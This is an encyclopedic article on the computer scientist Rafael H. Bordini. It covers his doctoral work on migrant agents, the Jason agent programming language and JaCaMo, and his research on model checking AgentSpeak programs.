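# Rafael H. Bordini: career and research on programming autonomous agents

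## Education, doctoral thesis and academic posts

Rafael Heitor Bordini is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on programming languages for autonomous agents and on proving how agent programs will behave. His best-known work is Jason, an agent programming language he developed with Jomi Hübner. He received his doctorate from University College London (UCL) in 1999 and then held posts at Liverpool, Durham and the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS). In March 2012 he joined the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS) in Porto Alegre.

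In this field, an agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. One common design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a program explicitly stores its beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (the plans it is committed to) and uses them to choose its actions. For example, a courier believes that a bridge is open, wants a parcel to arrive by noon, and has committed to the route over the bridge. If the courier hears on the radio that the bridge has closed, the belief and the plan change but the goal stays the same, so the courier picks another road. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and cooperate, compete or communicate, like couriers in one town who hand parcels to each other or compete for jobs.

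### Studies in Brazil and London

Bordini's first-person career summary at PUCRS begins with the doctorate, so the dates of his first degree and master's are not known here. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Contributions to an Anthropological Approach to the Cultural Adaptation of Migrant Agents*, Bordini (1999) thanks Rosa Viccari and Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa as his previous supervisors, and Hübner and Renata Vieira as his main collaborators of that time. These four collaborators from Brazil appear often in his later publications. He was already working on agent migration before the doctorate. The earliest publication on his page in the dblp computer science bibliography, *Rafael H. Bordini*, is a 1995 conference paper with Costa, Hübner and Viccari, "Linguistic Support for Agent Migration".

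CAPES, the Brazilian government agency for postgraduate studies, paid for Bordini's doctorate. John A. Campbell supervised it, with Philip Treleaven as second supervisor. Bordini mentions spending four years in the UCL department and finished in early 1999, which suggests he arrived in about 1995.

### An agent in a foreign society

Bordini's doctoral thesis is about an agent that joins a society of agents whose language and norms it does not know. He gives two reasons why an agent might do this. The new society may need the agent's abilities and persuade it to come, or the agent may need help with a goal that its old partners could not give.

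The usual answer in the 1990s was a common language. The Knowledge Sharing Effort, a research programme under the US defence research agency ARPA, had produced one, and many researchers expected its message format, KQML, to become universal. Bordini disagreed with this approach. He argued that designers around the world would not all adopt one language, and that even a society that began with the standard could drift away from it, because an intelligent and autonomous agent ought to be capable of "hanging loose" from its makers' conventions. He also wanted variety because people who use agents to simulate human societies learn more from agents that differ.

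He proposed that each society publish a formal description of its own language, which a newcomer could read with a suitable interpreter, instead of all societies sharing a universal language. He recognised the objection that the description language would then have to be standard. He replied that any description language will do if the newcomer can get an interpreter for it. I think this reply partly works, because it demands less than a shared language, but somebody still has to write the description and update it as the society changes.

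In Bordini's approach, an "anthropologist agent" would join a society and describe it, and ordinary migrants would later use the description. He took the agent's methods from ethnographic fieldwork. The agent takes part in the group's daily activity (participant observation), finds informants who are willing to answer questions, and keeps structured field notes. The theory came from cognitive anthropology, which treats a culture as a system for naming and sorting things and tries to recover that system from people's own words.

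In one chapter, Bordini turns this into a procedure written in the formal notation Z. The anthropologist agent presents sentences to its informants, who accept or reject them, and uses the answers to build a set of predicates for each term. Ideally, the set is just large enough to distinguish the term from every other term in the society. Bordini tried the procedure on the vocabulary of cricket. He concedes that the formalism does not guarantee a complete or correct result, so the agent has to keep checking.

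Anthropologists themselves had criticised the cognitive school for ignoring differences between members of the same culture. Bordini answers that this hardly matters for programs, because they have no free will to depart from the norm. That answer is hard to reconcile with his case against standards, which depends on agents being free to depart from the norm.

### The foreign cricketer

Chapter 6 of the thesis starts from a village cricket match in which the visitors are a player short and recruit a spectator, a Brazilian graduate student who doesn't know what cricket is. Bordini simulated a simplified game with one batsman against eleven fielders. Ten of the fielders follow rules he wrote by hand. The eleventh, the foreign agent, can run towards a ball and catch it, but has to learn when to chase the ball and where to throw it.

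It learns from the other fielders. The simulator records what they do and passes the cases to ID3, an early machine-learning algorithm that turns examples into a decision tree, a series of questions ending in a decision. Each chasing case records whether the ball is moving towards the player, how far its path lies from the player, and how fast it is going. Each throwing case records the distances to the two wickets, the wicketkeeper and the bowler, and whether the batsman is running. New trees replace old ones as the match goes on. In one run, the first chasing tree was built from seven cases, after less than five seconds of play, and a later one from 510.

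The later tree was short and sent the foreigner after any ball coming its way at 2.01 metres per second or more. In the hand-written rules, the wicketkeeper takes balls slower than 2 metres per second, so the algorithm had found the local threshold almost exactly. But it had not learned how the fielders divided the work, and the foreigner often set off after a ball that belonged to another player. When it noticed this, it stopped and its yellow circle on the screen turned pink, which Bordini calls blushing. He judges the behaviour "quite acceptable" for the game, but gives no error rate to compare with those of the local players.

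The experiment is also easier than the village match. Bordini supplied the list of relevant facts himself, as if the team captain had explained them, and he calls this a "gross simplification" of the migrant's problem. Working out which facts matter is a large part of understanding an unfamiliar game. He also says that the simulation does not test the anthropological techniques. It was meant to show whether ordinary learning methods could get a newcomer far enough into an activity for the fieldwork to begin, and they could for a game with fixed, simple rules.

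### Altruists and egoists

The other set of simulations, in chapter 7, grew out of joint work with Ana Bazzan and Campbell. The three also published "Moral Sentiments in Multi-Agent Systems", which dblp lists under a 1998 workshop. Their starting point was *The Origins of Virtue*, in which the science writer Matt Ridley argues that emotions such as guilt and compassion keep people from being "rational fools", who take what they can now and ruin their later prospects.

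The test bed was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the iterated version, players meet repeatedly and can respond to past behaviour. Bordini used the standard payoffs and deducted one point per game from each agent for dealing with others.

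| Own move | Other's move | Payoff | Payoff less the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

Each agent belonged to a group of altruists, a group of egoists or a mixed group. In each round, agents played in random pairs drawn from the whole population. Egoists always defected. Altruists treated outsiders with Tit-for-Tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. Towards members of their own group they followed a more generous rule that Bordini calls Moral Sentiments. Under this rule an altruist cooperates even with a known egoist, unless its own recent earnings are low and its partner's are high. In that case it defects, and so takes some help from the better-off partner. The study covered 168 combinations of group size, group make-up and other conditions,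 with a thousand runs of each.

Egoist groups gained points quickly at first and then fell behind, while altruist groups did best in the long run, mostly because of the payoffs in the table. An egoist gains four points the first time it meets a Tit-for-Tat player from another group, and nothing at any later meeting. After its first meetings, its score stagnates, or sinks into debt in versions of the simulation where idle agents also lose points to living costs. The egoists' long-run defeat therefore follows almost directly from the design. It shows the weakness of agents that always defect, but doesn't test self-interested agents shrewd enough to reciprocate. Bordini excluded such agents on purpose because he wanted to study generosity in the presence of real egoists.

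His more interesting result is that a group of half altruists and half egoists scored clearly above the midpoint between the all-altruist and all-egoist groups when its altruists used the generous rule. It would have scored at the midpoint if they had played Tit-for-Tat at home as well. Bordini compares this to giving money to a homeless person when nobody is looking, which leaves the giver worse off but the city as a whole better off.

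When an altruist cooperates with an egoist from its own group, the egoist gains more than the group does as a whole. The pair collects five points, against two if both had defected, but the altruist's share drops from one to zero while the egoist's rises from one to five. In the runs where altruists in effect always cooperated with their own group, the egoists in mixed groups consistently did better than the altruists beside them. The exception for hard times corrected this in the society where Bordini thought the rule worked best, though it slightly lowered the total. Even so, in some cases where a mixed group had very few egoists, those egoists had the best scores of all.

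### "Let Agents be Benevolent"

In Section 8.3 of the thesis, Bordini uses these results to argue against a view of autonomy that Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck had stated in 1996: "Autonomous agents are thus selfish agents." On their account, an agent takes on someone else's goal only when doing so serves a motive of its own.

Bordini traces this conclusion to the way researchers modelled kindness. If an agent adopts other agents' goals automatically, it is not autonomous. If it adopts them because it has a personal goal of being benevolent, it is pursuing its own goal, and a critic can call that selfish. Bordini proposes giving agents an emotional component alongside the rational one. By emotion he means only a mechanism that makes an agent behave as if it had emotions. An agent moved by something like compassion would then act freely and without calculating what it would gain. Bordini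 takes autonomy to be the freedom to choose how to behave, even in ways that do not serve one's present goals. He also gives a practical reason for his proposal. Agents with limited reasoning power cannot work out in advance when kindness will benefit them, so a standing disposition to be kind may serve them better than calculation.

He is right that autonomy does not entail selfishness, but the emotional component does little to show this. A goal can belong to an agent and still be about someone else's welfare, and that distinction is enough to answer d'Inverno and Luck without changing the agent's design. Someone who rejects the distinction won't be persuaded by the emotional component either, since an agent's emotions are as much its own as its goals are.

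The simulations support generosity within a group, with an exemption for members in difficulty, but they do not show that emotions help. The Moral Sentiments rule compares two agents' recent earnings and picks a move, and a programmer could write it into a purely goal-driven agent.

The case for benevolence is also limited to closed groups so far, because the simulations fix group membership, whereas the rest of the thesis is about agents that come and go. An egoist free to move would look for a group full of altruists, where it would gain most by defecting. Bordini noticed this and suggested that one could write rules of thumb for an egoist choosing a group. His plans for future work include that experiment and another in which agents learn each other's characters and may refuse to deal with some of them.

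Bordini also argues in this section that people everywhere recognise each other's emotions, and that if agents had emotions too, an anthropologist agent could use them to understand an unfamiliar society. But humans share emotions because they have a common evolutionary history, which programs by different designers lack. These programs would share emotions only if their designers agreed to build in the same ones, and that agreement would be a standard. Bordini comes close to saying this when he writes that agreement on emotions could remove the need to standardise other things.

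### Posts in Britain and Brazil

After his doctorate, Bordini returned to Porto Alegre as a visiting lecturer at UFRGS. He held the post until May 2002, according to his summary at PUCRS, which gives no starting date. He and Bazzan continued to work on agents with emotions, and dblp lists joint papers on the subject from 2001 and 2002. His research also changed direction in these years. He had written the cricket simulator in C and C++, partly because when he began there was little support for agent-oriented programming (writing software directly in terms of agents' beliefs, goals and plans). In 2001 he and Rodrigo Machado published a paper on running programs in AgentSpeak, the logic-based BDI language that Anand Rao had proposed in 1996 and that Jason later extended.

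According to the career summary, Bordini was a postdoctoral researcher at Liverpool from June 2002 to May 2004. His first papers with Michael Fisher and Michael Wooldridge on verifying agent programs date from this period. From July 2004 to January 2009 he was a lecturer in computer science at Durham. *Introdução ao Desenvolvimento de Sistemas Multiagentes com Jason* (Hübner, Bordini and Vieira, 2004), an introduction to Jason in Portuguese, gives his Durham address, which is independent evidence of that post.

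He returned to UFRGS as an associate professor in July 2009. The summary lists no post for the five months before that. The website for the Jason textbook by Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge also lists him at UFRGS but gives no date. In March 2012 he moved to PUCRS, in the same city, again as an associate professor.

In April 2019 Bordini began a stay in Europe as a visiting professor, as PUCRS's *School of Technology faculty serves as Visiting Professor in Italy and UK* (2019) reported that month. He planned to divide eleven months between Viviana Mascardi's group in Genoa and Wooldridge's in Oxford. PUCRS's *Rafael Heitor Bordini to go to Università deli Studi di Genova* describes his plans. In Genoa he would combine ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain, with argumentation, in which conclusions are accepted or rejected based on formally represented arguments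 for and against them. He hoped the work could be used in health care and in autonomous vehicles that rescue disaster victims. In Oxford he meant to write a practical introduction to multi-agent systems. His PUCRS staff profile, *Rafael Heitor Bordini*, describes the stay as a sabbatical with CAPES funding.

He probably remained at PUCRS into 2025, but no dated source confirms his post for that year or for 2026. The undated staff profile lists him as an associate professor, but its text comes from the time of the sabbatical. In April 2025, dblp still listed PUCRS as his affiliation, with papers up to 2024. The affiliation entry may be old, because it used the name of the informatics faculty, FACIN, while the university's own news already placed him in its School of Technology in 2019.

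## Jason, the agent programming language built with Jomi Hübner

Jason is an open-source Java program that runs agents in an extended version of AgentSpeak. Rao's original AgentSpeak, from 1996, condensed the main ideas of the Procedural Reasoning System, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had introduced in 1987. The programmer writes the plans for such an agent beforehand, because working them out from first principles can take too long for a program that has to act in real time. The agent then chooses among the plans as its situation changes.

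### From Rao's language to a working interpreter

Rao's AgentSpeak was useful for theory but hard to build systems with. In a 2006 paper on plan patterns, Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge called it too abstract for developing multi-agent systems. Its agents could not send each other messages. They had to choose which event to deal with and which plan to use, but Rao did not explain how a programmer should define those choices. The syntax let plans respond to the deletion of a goal, but Rao did not explain what deleting a goal meant. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) points out that AgentSpeak also had no mechanism for updating beliefs. A Jason agent, by contrast, updates its beliefs from what it perceives.

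Bordini and his colleagues filled these gaps over several years. In a 2001 paper, he and Machado ran AgentSpeak programs on the existing SIM_AGENT toolkit. In 2002 Bordini, Bazzan, Victor Lesser and three others added internal actions, pieces of ordinary code that an agent runs as part of its reasoning. Álvaro Moreira and Bordini published a formal semantics for the language that year, and Jason began as an implementation of that semantics.

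Bordini and Hübner wrote Jason together, and its first releases date from Bordini's time at Liverpool. A model-checking project there, coordinated by Fisher, produced an early AgentSpeak model in Java. Hübner also supplied his communication software, SACI, which let one Jason system run across several computers. In *Jason*, the manual for release 0.9.5, Bordini and Hübner (2007) describe the software as, to their knowledge, the first full interpreter for an improved AgentSpeak. They add that they built it in their spare time and had tested it very little.

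### Plans and the reasoning cycle

A plan in AgentSpeak has a triggering event, a context and a body. This one comes from the manual:

```
+concert(A,V) : likes(A) <- !book_tickets(A,V).
```

The triggering event, before the colon, is a new belief that artist A will play at venue V. The context, between the colon and the arrow, is the condition under which the agent may use the plan, here that it likes the artist. The body, after the arrow, is what the agent then does. In this plan it adopts the goal of booking tickets, marked by the exclamation mark, and it needs another plan to achieve that goal. A question mark instead would make it a test goal, which looks something up in the agent's beliefs.

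A Jason agent runs in a loop. *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason* (2007), the slides for the textbook of the same name by Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge, divide each pass into ten steps:

1. Perceive the environment.
2. Update the beliefs. Each change becomes an event.
3. Collect messages from other agents.
4. Select a message that the agent is willing to accept.
5. Select one event to deal with.
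6. Find the relevant plans, whose triggering event matches.
7. Keep the applicable plans, whose context follows from the agent's beliefs.
8. Choose one applicable plan and add it to the intentions.
9. Select one intention to work on.
10. Execute a single step of it.

An intention is a stack of plans. When a plan posts a goal, the plan for that goal goes on top, and the one underneath waits for it to finish. Because the agent executes only one step per cycle, it can detect changes between any two steps and work on several intentions in turn. Programmers can mark a plan as atomic if it needs to run without interruption. They can also replace the functions that select messages, events, plans and intentions with their own Java code.

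The manual includes a program for a robot, r1, that collects garbage on Mars with an unreliable arm. In the simplified version below, a slip of the arm counts as a failed action. Words that start with @ are labels.

```
checking(slots).
@spot  +garbage(r1) : checking(slots) <- !pick_up(garb).
@grab  +!pick_up(G) : garbage(r1)     <- pick(G).
@gone  +!pick_up(G) : not garbage(r1) <- true.
@retry -!pick_up(G) : true            <- !pick_up(G).
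```

In the first cycle the robot perceives garbage, so it adds the belief `garbage(r1)`, which creates an event. Only `@spot` has a matching trigger, and its context holds because the robot believes it is checking slots. The plan becomes a new intention. Its one step posts the goal of picking up the garbage, which creates another event, and the intention waits.

In the second cycle, `@grab` and `@gone` are both relevant to the new goal, but only `@grab` is applicable, since the garbage is still there. Jason puts `@grab` on top of the waiting intention and runs `pick(garb)`. The arm slips and the environment reports failure. When an action fails, its plan fails too, so Jason creates the event `-!pick_up(garb)`.

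In the third cycle, `@retry` responds to that event by posting the goal again, and in the fourth the robot tries again. If the arm holds this time, `@grab` finishes, and the plans beneath it can finish too.

The plan `@gone` is needed in case another robot removes the garbage after the slip, because `@grab` then no longer applies. Jason treats a goal without an applicable plan as a failure, so without `@gone` the robot would keep posting the goal and failing forever.

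Bordini and Hübner invented this use of `-!` events, and they suspected that Rao had meant the notation for something else. They defined it formally three years after the manual, in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* (2010). When a rule fails, an ordinary logic program can backtrack and try another. But an agent has already changed the world by then, and it may have to undo some of its actions before it tries something else. The programmer can write this cleanup in a plan for the `-!` event. If there is no such plan, Jason drops the whole intention.

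Failure handling also made stricter goals possible. By default, an agent treats a goal as achieved when its plan finishes, even if the plan hasn't produced the intended result. Hübner and colleagues showed how to write plans that check the result. In one pattern from the slides, the plan for a goal g ends with the test `?g`, which fails unless the agent believes g. If the test fails, a retry plan posts the goal again. An agent with this pattern is "blindly committed" and will pursue even an impossible goal forever.

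### What a message does to its receiver

Bordini had argued in his thesis against relying on KQML as a universal language for agents. Jason's message types nevertheless come largely from KQML, which draws on speech-act theory, the philosophical view that speaking is a way of acting on the hearer. The disagreement now was about how to define a message's meaning. Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin had defined each KQML message by what the sender and receiver must believe and want before and after it. Nobody can check whether an arbitrary program satisfies such a definition, because there is no general way to tell what it believes.

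Vieira, Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, avoided this problem by defining each message in terms of its effect on an AgentSpeak agent's data. The paper extends an earlier account by Moreira, Vieira and Bordini. In AgentSpeak a belief is an entry in the agent's belief base, so anyone can check it. The definitions hold only for AgentSpeak agents, although designers of other languages can borrow the approach.

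Suppose that agent j sends "tell b" and the receiver accepts the message. The rule is then

beliefs′ = beliefs + b[j]

events′ = events ∪ {⟨+b[j], ⊤⟩}

The label [j] records who supplied the belief, and ⊤ means that the event did not come from an existing intention. An "achieve g" message leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged and gives it the event ⟨+!g, ⊤⟩, a new goal. The other message types work similarly.

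| Message | Effect on a receiver that accepts it |
|---|---|
| tell | Adds a belief, with the sender as its source |
| untell | Removes the sender as a source, and the belief too if it has no other source |
| achieve | Adds a new-goal event |
| unachieve | Adds a goal-deletion event |
| tell-how | Adds plans to the plan library |
| untell-how | Removes plans from the library |
| ask-if, ask-all, ask-how | Sends back beliefs or plans, while the asker's intention waits |

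The paper's example is a team of firefighting robots. A robot in a helicopter sees the fire spreading south and tells the commander. The commander's new belief triggers a plan, which sends an "achieve" message to the robot nearest that part of the building, asking it to take up a post there.

The firefighter does not have to obey, because every rule depends on a function called SocAcc, for social acceptance, which the programmer writes. An agent discards any message that fails it. The function might check whether the sender has authority over the receiver or whether the receiver wishes to act altruistically towards the sender, an idea that recalls Bordini's thesis. Even an accepted "achieve" message only creates an event, and the receiver's own plans determine what happens next. The programmer can also use the source labels to restrict when a plan applies. For example, a rescue plan can require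 that the agent itself saw the drowning person, and a plan about cheating can require two named witnesses.

The formal rule for "unachieve" works badly with Jason's failure handling. The rule creates the same kind of event as a failed plan, so if somebody asked the garbage robot to stop picking up garbage, `@retry` would post the goal again. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that dropping an intention properly needs special mechanisms, which Jason already had but their semantics did not yet include.

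They also use the semantics to prove that two agents can reach a state in which both believe b and each believes that the other does. The agents must have the same three short plans, accept each other's messages and eventually deal with every event and intention. The proof is possible because the rules define exactly what each message changes. It assumes that messages arrive and that no other plan deletes the belief in the meantime.

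### The 2007 textbook and the spread of Jason

Until October 2007, people learning Jason had a manual that its authors called preliminary and a tutorial paper, *BDI Agent Programming in AgentSpeak Using Jason* (2006), also by Bordini and Hübner. Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge then published *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak using Jason* (2007), a full guide of 292 pages. The book starts with a "hello world" program and goes on to simulated environments, communication, advanced goals and the formal semantics. It has exercises for advanced students and two worked case studies, a team of gold miners and an electronic bookstore.

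By 2010 Bordini and Hübner counted more than 500 downloads a month and knew of courses in 15 countries that used Jason. They credit its popularity to the simplicity of the language and the practical features they had added, often at users' request. The book probably helped too, since lecturers could now teach from it, but the download figures start too late to compare use before and after its publication. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people built something with Jason. The 2007 manual had listed only a few applications, including a simulation of urban growth and a storehouse robot in virtual reality.

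As Jason steadily gained features, its formal semantics fell behind the software. The book described most of the features clearly, but in words rather than formal definitions. This mattered to Bordini because a method for proving what a program will do can only cover features that are precisely defined. The 2010 paper added formal semantics for plan failure and for the internal actions that check or drop goals. It left other features for later, such as the Prolog-style rules that Jason allows among an agent's beliefs.

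### JaCaMo

Jason describes individual agents well but offers less help with their environment and organisation. Its programmers wrote simulated environments directly in Java, and each agent's plans had to keep track of any team roles or duties. JaCaMo combines Jason with two other systems that fill these gaps. CArtAgO, which Ricci and others developed, represents the environment as a set of artifacts, like a shared noticeboard or a machine with buttons. Each has properties that agents can observe and operations they can use. Moise, by Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier, describes the organisation's groups, roles and norms, and how its members coordinate their plans. Boissier, Bordini, Hübner and Ricci published a textbook on the combined platform, *Multi-Agent Oriented Programming*, in 2020.

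*LFC* (Cardoso, Ferrando and Papacchini, 2020) describes a good example of JaCaMo in use, a team of ten agents that had to explore a grid and share what they found. A team artifact held the shared data, including the maps that agents merged when they met, so the programmers did not have to write their own locks to stop agents from overwriting each other's entries. Each agent also had its own artifact for communicating with the game server. The programmers did not have time to use Moise, so each agent stored its current role as a belief. This worked, but it lacked the automatic role tracking that Moise provides.

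### Reactions without goals

In the garbage program, `@spot` makes the robot react to garbage, but the programmer's goal of clearing the planet appears nowhere in the code. Bordini came to see this as a general flaw in BDI languages, including his own. He, Hübner, Rem Collier and Ricci presented the criticism in an extended abstract at the 2020 AAMAS conference, the main international meeting on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, and later released a full version.

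Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose thirst triggers a plan to make tea. The agent has no record that it has tea as a goal, so it cannot reason about that goal. The programmer also cannot reuse the plan when a guest asks for tea, because thirst is built into it. Reactions that belong to a larger task cause a related problem. A cleaning robot may need to respond to a low battery differently during different jobs, but nothing in the plan library connects the plans for these reactions to the jobs they belong to.

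Their remedy is to require every top-level plan to have a goal. Such a plan can contain smaller plans and reactive rules as well as ordinary steps. It can also have a goal condition. When the agent comes to believe that this condition holds, it drops the goal and any plans it had stacked up to achieve it. When a belief changes, the interpreter goes through the agent's intentions one at a time and runs a matching reaction in each intention that has one. So a reaction is available only while the agent is pursuing the goal it belongs to.

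This makes the purpose of a reaction explicit, but it requires more work from the programmer. An agent with no active goals would ignore every change around it, so a robot that should always recharge needs a standing goal of keeping its battery charged. Another program also cannot override an enclosed plan, because the interpreter looks inside the current intention before it looks elsewhere. Bordini and colleagues consider this useful when a behaviour should not change, and leave a plan outside when others may want to replace it.

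They built the model into Jason and into ASTRA, a related platform that Collier helped develop, creating Jason(ER) and ASTRA(ER). They tested these versions on the Contract Net Protocol, in which an initiator announces a task, participants bid or refuse, and the initiator awards the contract. One initiator dealt with eleven participants and stopped waiting once all had answered or four seconds had passed. The researchers ran increasing numbers of these negotiations at once. Jason(ER)'s running time grew in proportion to the number of negotiations, and it was faster than plain Jason. ASTRA(ER) was also faster than ASTRA, with almost identical code.

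Plain Jason lost time in two ways. Its initiator considered the plans for handling answers while it was still sending out announcements, when those plans could not yet apply. It also had to check that it was not already awarding the same contract, which takes longer the more intentions an agent has. In Jason(ER), the reactions to bids exist only during the bidding, and the award follows as the next goal in the plan.

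A single protocol is weak evidence for a general gain in speed, and Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement over Jason may be specific to this application. They put more emphasis on their claim that the new programs are clearer. Their listings support that claim, since one line of the new initiator shows the whole sequence of announcing, collecting bids and awarding. But they wrote both versions and did not test whether other programmers find the new style easier. Both comparisons are also between agent languages, so they don't show how Jason would perform against actor languages such as Erlang, which also run many processes that exchange messages.

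### Contest teams and language models

The best evidence that people can build demanding systems with Jason comes from the annual Multi-Agent Programming Contest, where teams of agents compete in a simulated world. In 2006 Bordini, Hübner and their colleague Tralamazza won with a team of four gold miners and a leader that helped coordinate them. Vieira and colleagues report that the message types were important in designing the team. The team later became a case study in the textbook.

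The Liverpool team of Cardoso and colleagues, which did not include Bordini, won the 2019 contest. That year, two teams of ten agents competed to assemble structures out of blocks. Agents could see only five cells away and did not know their position on the map. When an agent saw a teammate, it could not tell which one it was, so it asked the whole team what they could see and compared the answers. The program's basic architecture came from earlier JaCaMo entries, including one by a PUCRS team in 2016.

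The win shows that Jason agents can run a large team under time pressure and call on a specialised program when they need one, but it is limited evidence for the language itself. Cardoso and colleagues say their use of Fast Downward, an existing planning program, set them apart from other teams. It searched for the best route for up to one second of each four-second turn, which is the kind of planning from first principles that AgentSpeak leaves out. The contest also exists to promote agent programming, so winning it does not show that Jason would beat a conventional language.

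Researchers have only begun to connect languages like Jason with large language models. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which describes how to call language models from ASTRA programs, cites a survey that found little work of this kind in agent toolkits. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one example, ChatBDI, which combines language models with BDI agents based on Jason. The language model serves as an interface, so people can talk to the agents in ordinary language.

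NatBDI, another system that *Contemporary Agent Technology* covers, uses a language model in the reasoning cycle. Developers write plans in a restricted form of natural language, and the model checks whether a plan's context follows from the agent's beliefs. Jason does this check with a logical test that has a definite answer. Using a model instead lets an agent work with beliefs in plain text, but an error by the model can make the agent choose a plan that does not fit its situation.

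## Proving and monitoring what agent programs do

Testing an agent program shows only how it behaves in the runs tested. Model checking automatically searches every state the program can reach to check whether a stated property always holds. Bordini began publishing on model checking for AgentSpeak in 2003, with Fisher, Wooldridge, Willem Visser of NASA's Ames Research Center, and Carmen Pardavila.

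### Checking a small agent

Suppose the garbage robot from the Jason manual has one piece to pick up, and its arm can slip at most twice. One property worth checking is that whenever the robot intends to pick up the garbage, it will eventually stop believing that the garbage is there. As a formula:

□((Int r1 pick_up(garb)) ⇒ ◇¬(Bel r1 garbage(r1)))

Here □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Int and Bel refer to the intentions and beliefs of the robot, r1.

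A model checker looks for a run that breaks the property. The arm can grip at the first, second or third attempt, which gives three runs, and the belief disappears in all of them, so the property holds. If the arm could slip any number of times, the model checker would return the run in which it slips forever as a counterexample. The proof therefore depends on the programmer's assumptions about the arm as well as on the robot's plans.

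### From an AgentSpeak program to a verdict

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2004) point out in *Model Checking Rational Agents* that developers usually check an abstract model of a system and can still make mistakes when they write the code. Bordini's group wanted to check the agent program itself, so they built CASP (Checking AgentSpeak Programs), a set of tools that translates agents for existing model checkers. This saved them from writing their own model checker and let them use more than a decade of other people's work.

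The method starts by making the program finite, since a search of every state may otherwise never end. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, 2006) describes a restricted language, AgentSpeak(F), that allows only simple constants and variables as terms. For one of the two model checkers, the programmer must also limit how many beliefs, pending events, active plans and unread messages an agent can have at once. If an agent exceeds a limit, the check stops with an error, so setting a limit too low does not produce a false proof.

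CASP then translates the agents, including their reasoning cycle, either into the modelling language Promela for the model checker Spin, or into Java for Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker that analyses compiled Java programs. In the Promela version, each main stage of the reasoning cycle runs without interruption, and Spin tries every order in which the agents could take turns. A proof therefore holds however fast the agents run relative to each other. The programmer writes the environment by hand, in Promela or Java.

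Neither model checker has a notion of belief or intention, so the method defines these in terms of an agent's data:

- **Bel**: the agent believes a statement if it is in the belief base.
- **Int**: the agent intends a goal if one of its current or suspended intentions contains a plan for that goal.
- **Des**: the agent desires a goal if it intends it, or if the goal is waiting as an event that the agent has not yet dealt with.
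- **Does**: the agent does an action if that action is the next one the environment will carry out.

With these definitions, CASP can turn a property into a formula of linear temporal logic, a standard logic for describing the order of events, which both tools could check. This means properties can't express one agent's beliefs about another's beliefs. The model checker either confirms the property or produces a run that breaks it, and the programmer has to work out whether the mistake is in the program, the environment or the property.

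### Two robots and an incinerator

The 2006 paper applies the method to an earlier version of the garbage program. Robot r1 searches a 25-square grid, carries any garbage it finds to robot r2, and returns to where it stopped searching. Robot r2 burns the garbage. Two pieces of garbage lie in random squares, and r1 never needs more than three attempts to pick one up.

In an early version, r1 reacted to new garbage while still delivering the previous piece. The model checker found this programming mistake, which only mattered when the second piece lay on r1's route, a layout a tester could easily have missed.

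Bordini and colleagues checked six properties of the final version, and five held. The one that failed had looked correct to them:

□((Bel r1 garbage(r1)) ⇒ ◇garbage(r2))

This means that if r1 believes there is garbage at its own location, there will eventually be garbage at r2's location. But when r1 delivers the last piece, it is at r2's location and believes there is garbage there. If r2 burns the piece before r1 updates its beliefs, r1 briefly still believes the garbage is there, although it is gone and no more will ever reach r2. The robots did their job in this run, so the mistake was in the property.

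They also measured the cost of checking that r1 at some point both intends to continue its search and believes that it is checking squares:

◇((Int r1 continue(check)) ∧ (Bel r1 checking(slots)))

| Tool | States, random garbage | Memory, random garbage | Time, random garbage | Time, fixed garbage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin | 333,413 | 211 MB | 66 seconds | 5 seconds |
| JPF | 236,946 | 367 MB | 18 hours 49 minutes | 77 seconds |

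With random garbage, JPF took about a thousand times as long as Spin, although it visited fewer states. JPF works on the compiled Java program, which is much slower than working on an abstract model. Bordini and colleagues had used an old version of JPF and expected a specialised one to be at least ten times faster. AgentSpeak(F) also lacked the plan-failure handling that Jason programmers rely on, so these proofs did not extend to all Jason programs.

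### Removing irrelevant plans

Each added agent multiplies the number of possible states. If one robot can be in 100 situations, two can be in up to 10,000 combinations and three in up to a million. A single agent that pursues several intentions at once causes the same problem, because it can interleave their steps in many ways.

Bordini's group responded with property-based slicing, which, before the check begins, removes the plans that cannot affect the property. In *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (2004), Bordini, Fisher and colleagues adapted a method for slicing logic programs. Their algorithm builds a graph that links each plan's trigger to the plan's steps, each action to the changes it can cause in the environment, and those changes to the plans they can trigger. It keeps only the plans from which a path leads to something named in the property.

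Bordini and his colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated Mars rover with 25 plans. The scenario was based on a real failure in which the Sojourner rover positioned itself badly in front of a rock, collected no useful data and never got another chance to visit it. One property they checked was that whenever the rover places its spectrometer arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned. The four plans for sending data to Earth only matter after that point, so the algorithm removed them, which cut checking time by 25.6% and memory use by 33%.

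Another property was that once the rover intends to transmit its remaining data, it eventually has no unsent data. Here slicing removed only the plan for reacting to ordinary rocks, but it cut the time by about 26% and the memory by about 21%. Without that plan, the rover no longer starts a new intention for each rock it notices during transmission. Spin's own slicing algorithm did not reduce the number of states.

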